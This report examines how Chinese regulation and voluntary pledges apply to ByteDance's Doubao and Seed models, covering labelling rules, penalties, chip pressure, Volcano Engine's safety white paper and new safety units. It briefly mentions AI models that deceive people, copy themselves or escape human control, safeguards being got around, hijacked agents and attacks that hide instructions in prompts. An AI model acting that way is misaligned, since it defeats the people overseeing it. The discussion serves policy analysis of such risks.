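ByteDance must label what Doubao and its video model Seedance generate. The interim measures carried this duty over from the deep-synthesis provisions, and separate labelling measures added detail from 1 September 2025. Providers must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. For a video, the visible label must appear on the opening frame and near the player. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

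Platforms that distribute content must check its metadata for the hidden label and mark the content as AI-generated if they find it. When someone makes a clip with Seedance and posts it on Douyin, ByteDance therefore has duties both as the provider of the AI tool and as the platform. Removing the metadata makes the platform's check harder, but platforms must also mark content they suspect is AI-generated.

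Regulators also added rules in 2026 for AI services that imitate human interaction, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Doubao has offered conversational characters since its launch, so the rules may cover parts of it.

### Penalties

The fines are small for a company of ByteDance's size. If a provider fails to file an algorithm as required, regulators can issue a warning and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $15,000. They can also cancel a filing obtained with false documents.

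Under the interim measures for generative AI, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, regulators can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Suspension is the most important threat to ByteDance because it would cut Doubao off from its users.

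App stores can also enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store removed almost 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China and told developers that they lacked the required permits, according to Han Kun.

Regulators are not known to have publicly penalized Doubao or Seedance under the AI rules, but they may still have had complaints. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, so officials can probably get changes made privately.

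### What the checks look for

Content control is the main purpose of the generative-AI review. The interim measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they prohibit content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. In the 2024 document, eight of the 31 risk categories come under those values and nine concern discrimination. The keyword list and the bank of questions to refuse need to cover only these 17. The other 14 deal with commercial violations, individual rights, and accuracy in specialised uses. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the officials' tests to focus on content security.

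Consumer protection is more prominent in the 2022 provisions. Douyin must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use their habits to charge them unfairly different prices. It must also protect children from content that could harm them or encourage addiction. The algorithm filing does little to verify compliance, since officials receive the company's own assessment.

Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The refusal bank could well include a question about explosives, but a model's refusal to answer doesn't show what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

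The interim measures also exempt research and internal use as long as the company does not offer the technology to the public in mainland China, so Seed could train a far more capable model and use it inside ByteDance without registering it. A regulator concerned about what people read in a chatbot's answers has little reason to look at such a model, but one concerned about cyberattacks or loss of control would want to examine it well before launch. The registration system gives the CAC test accounts and a way to delay products, which it could use to check for these risks.

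### Pressure over chips

The state's influence over ByteDance's chip purchases could affect what its models can do more than the registers do. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and the best-known supplier is Nvidia, an American company. The US government restricts which of Nvidia's chips can be exported to China, while the Chinese government wants Chinese companies to buy from domestic makers.

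ByteDance raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from a preliminary 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), according to two unnamed people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). It was giving domestic chips a larger share of the budget, which Feng did not quantify, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly to heed Beijing's call. Other Chinese technology companies were doing the same, so the shift is not evidence of an order to ByteDance in particular.

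News outlets have reported more specific instructions, citing unnamed sources. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That November The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Neither the instructions nor any legal basis for them has been published, so it is unclear whether ByteDance could have challenged them.

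Beijing can also block chip imports. Feng reported that, as of May 2026, the American government had approved exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China, but Beijing had not yet allowed Chinese companies to import it. Even if ByteDance's board approved the money for such chips, the company could be unable to import them. It could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese import rules do not apply, but it would then depend more on American export policy.

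## What ByteDance says and promises on AI regulation and safety

ByteDance has made one confirmed safety commitment on advanced AI models. In December 2024, its cloud business, Volcano Engine, signed a set of promises published by a Chinese industry alliance. ByteDance has not joined the better-known commitments that OpenAI, Google and other developers made in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets are voluntary, unlike the security assessment that Chinese regulators require for Doubao.

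### The Seoul commitments

By February 2025, 20 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but ByteDance had not. The commitments concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last changed on 7 February 2025.

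A signatory promises to publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess its models for severe risks and when it would refuse to release a model. For example, the company might decide not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon unless the model has effective safeguards.

Nobody can enforce the promise, but outsiders can see which companies have published a framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve that had done so in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. None of the three Chinese signatories was on METR's list, so signing did not guarantee publication. ByteDance was not on it either, though the list would not include anything it has published since.

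Singer writes that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit but does not say which ones, so it is unclear whether ByteDance declined to sign or was never invited.

### The Chinese commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of the industry ministry, published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. The 17 original signatories include Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, but not ByteDance Ltd. or the subsidiary in which the state owns 1%.

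The document does not specify whether a subsidiary's signature covers the rest of its group. Volcano Engine sells access to the Doubao models, but Seed develops them, so a promise to test models before release would mean little if it did not cover Seed.

Singer found the Chinese and Seoul texts similar, sometimes down to the wording. Signatories to both agree to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and to disclose what the models can and cannot do. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure security. Under it, companies should also set "realistic safety risk baselines", but they do not commit to hold back a model that crosses one. Seoul signatories do promise to hold back such models, and this is the main commitment of theirs that Volcano Engine has not made.

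China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the apparent agreement with Western ideas an "imagined convergence". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company can use it for anything from encrypting customer data to preventing a model from escaping human control. Volcano Engine's own publications mostly use it to mean data security.

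Outside checks on the Chinese commitments are still weak. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that drafted the commitments, reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the number of signatories had risen to 22 by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed a total of 43 safety practices, but CAICT did not name the companies, so Volcano Engine's participation is unconfirmed. CAICT described testing whether such disclosures are true as a future task.

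The voluntary commitments could still become binding. Singer notes that recommendations by the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ByteDance must now file its algorithms under those rules.

### What Volcano Engine has published

Volcano Engine's most detailed safety document is a white paper for business customers, *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025). It covers much of the Chinese market, since Volcano Engine had 49.2% of the country's public-cloud market for large models in the first half of 2025, according to figures the company cites from the research firm IDC.

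The white paper contains material on all six of the alliance's commitments, though in very uneven detail.

| Commitment | What Volcano Engine describes |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team and manage risk | Attack and review teams, with checks before each launch |
| Test models before release or update | Regular red-teaming and several banks of test questions, without results |
| Protect training and user data | Encryption, access controls and customer-held keys, in detail |
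| Secure the infrastructure | Attack drills, rewards for reporting flaws, and firmware updates |
| Disclose capabilities, limits and risks | General risks of generative AI, without test results for a particular model |
| Research frontier risks | AgentArmor, a tool that monitors AI agents and blocks untrusted actions |

Volcano Engine says it sorts sensitive questions into three levels when training Doubao to handle them. A "red-line" question gets a stock reply, and a high-risk one gets an "authoritative correct" answer. For a question in the grey area, the model adds wording that lowers the risk and guides the user's values. Reviewers feed the failures they find back into training. The company says it also releases new versions gradually and tightens its reviews during emergencies and on major sensitive dates.

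These procedures mainly concern content and closely match the official assessment, which penalises both unacceptable answers and needless refusals. The white paper's list of risks covers stolen models, leaked data, poisoned training material and hijacked agents, along with illegal content. It does not include help with biological or chemical weapons, or a model that deceives its developers, though Volcano Engine may test for these elsewhere.

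The company also cites outside certificates. In February 2025 the certification firm DNV confirmed that Volcano Engine met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for this standard check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so the certificate is reasonable evidence of an organised process, but it does not show how often Doubao gives dangerous answers.

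Many American developers publish a system card with each major model, which describes its safety tests and gives at least some of the results. Volcano Engine's white paper is about a platform, and its section on model testing gives no pass rates, so readers cannot use it to compare two versions of Doubao, or Doubao with a competitor.

Chinese institutions run tests outside the companies. CAICT and more than 30 other organisations have built a safety benchmark with over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding instructions in a prompt. CAICT's report does not give scores for individual companies. In separate tests, CAICT found that language models made things up in more than 10% of their outputs, and models handling several media in more than 30%. It did not name those models, so the figures cannot be applied to Doubao.

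### Later pledges and promises about content

ByteDance's part in later safety pledges is less clear. In July 2025 CAICT led the release of a broader Chinese framework that adds promises on frontier risks and international cooperation, but it is uncertain whether companies signed it separately. A year later the China Internet Association published a pact on how AI agents handle personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Baidu took part, but it is unconfirmed whether ByteDance did. In September 2026 the heads of several American technology companies signed a White House agreement to tighten safety controls on frontier models, according to 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控* (2026).

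Douyin and TikTok have also made promises about AI, but these concern what people see on the apps. According to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025), Douyin was one of eight platforms that signed a pledge with Beijing's consumer association in December 2025, after a three-month investigation found undisclosed AI-generated hosts and misleading marketing.

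TikTok has adopted parts of C2PA, an industry standard for recording in a file's metadata where an image or video came from. CAICT notes that this information is easily lost when someone edits a file or moves it to another platform. Toutiao said it blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024.

A platform can keep all of these promises while its parent company trains a model with dangerous abilities. The promises should therefore not count as commitments on frontier models, even when companies describe both kinds of pledge as "responsible AI".

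### What ByteDance's leaders have said

Liang Rubo gave his most recent reported speech on AI at a product event on 15 September 2026 for Lark, ByteDance's workplace software. He called AI a larger change than the personal computer, the web or the mobile phone, and explained why ByteDance had brought Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine closer together two months earlier. Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) reported no remarks on regulation or safety, but this is weak evidence of Liang's views because the event was about products.

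Zhang Yiming's recent comments on AI became public through accounts of internal Seed meetings. Seed stated the clearest public position on AI risk in October 2026, when it said it would invest in safety over the long term as its models became more capable.

ByteDance's attitude to regulation is clearer from what Volcano Engine does. The white paper explains customers' legal duties and treats compliance as a minimum, but does not argue for stricter or looser rules. Volcano Engine also takes part in several national standards committees and says it contributed to standards on AI computing platforms and big-data security. This means ByteDance can influence some of the technical requirements it must meet, although the white paper does not describe what it proposed.

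### The new safety departments of 2026

ByteDance reorganised its safety work twice in 2026. TechNode reported that Wang Yinglei, who previously worked on livestreaming and platform responsibility at TikTok, heads the AI data and safety department that became public in August. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. Its known work is finding, generating and cleaning training data, and setting standards for data quality.

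Data work can make a model safer, for instance by removing instructions for making weapons from the training data. But none of the department's reported tasks involves testing finished models for dangerous abilities. It is also not known who Wang reports to or whether the department can delay a model's release.

Seed also reorganised in August, creating four departments, none with "safety" in its name. They cover training data, reinforcement learning, workplace models and chat models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

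Two months later Seed added a unit called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. Preparedness usually means finding out whether a model could help cause severe harm, and having safeguards ready before it can. The news came from an internal email obtained by the Chinese outlet The Paper, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reported that The Paper called the unit the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

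Seed then began recruiting ten researchers worldwide for the unit, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026) reported that the researchers will work in China and the United States on automated searches for vulnerabilities, risk monitoring and the safety of agents.

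This is the strongest sign so far that ByteDance is working on the risks that the Chinese registration process mostly leaves out. Ten is a small number for a company with about 120,000 employees, though it is unclear how many safety researchers Seed already had. ByteDance has not said whether the unit will see models early or whether Seed's managers must act on what it finds, and the unit's influence will depend on both.

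### Zhang's decision on distillation

In July 2026 Zhang told Seed's researchers that they would not rely on distillation to improve their models, even if that meant falling behind competitors for a time. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

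Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones without controversy, but using a competitor's model this way without permission is disputed. American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and some have accused Chinese companies of doing so.

Hess (2026), in *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, reported that concern about American scrutiny was one reason for Zhang's decision and discussed his remarks in the context of these accusations. ByteDance has more to lose from such a dispute than most Chinese developers because it still owns part of TikTok's American venture and could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Pride may also have influenced the decision, since Zhang reportedly wants Seed to compete with the leading American laboratories, and a team that copies their outputs would find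 it hard to overtake them.

It is unclear how widely the decision applies. Hess described it as companywide, but TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the original report was about a Seed meeting and did not mention a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Seed may therefore still distil its own models.

Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Seed complies. A model that calls itself by a competitor's name may have been trained on that competitor's answers, but it may also have picked up those answers from ordinary web pages. The decision is better evidence of Zhang's authority over Seed than of a policy on safety.

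### Do China's rules make up for the lack of disclosure?

ByteDance has published less about severe AI risks than the leading American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have public policies on these risks, which anyone can compare with what each company later does. ByteDance has no known public threshold at which it would stop developing or releasing a model. This is less unusual among Chinese companies, none of which were on METR's list of companies with such policies.

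A defender of ByteDance could answer that its models already face compulsory checks. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the registration system to licensing and counted 302 registered AI systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year. The rules Doubao already has to follow are in one respect a stronger constraint than a published framework, because ByteDance cannot waive the Chinese review, while an American company can rewrite its own safety policy.

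This answer is convincing for political content, discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated material. The American frameworks, however, are mainly about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The answer is much less convincing for these risks, because the Chinese assessment sets no test for those abilities and does not cover models that ByteDance uses only internally.

The Chinese review also results in little public disclosure. Test results are not published, so outsiders do not know how Doubao performed even on the risks the assessment covers.
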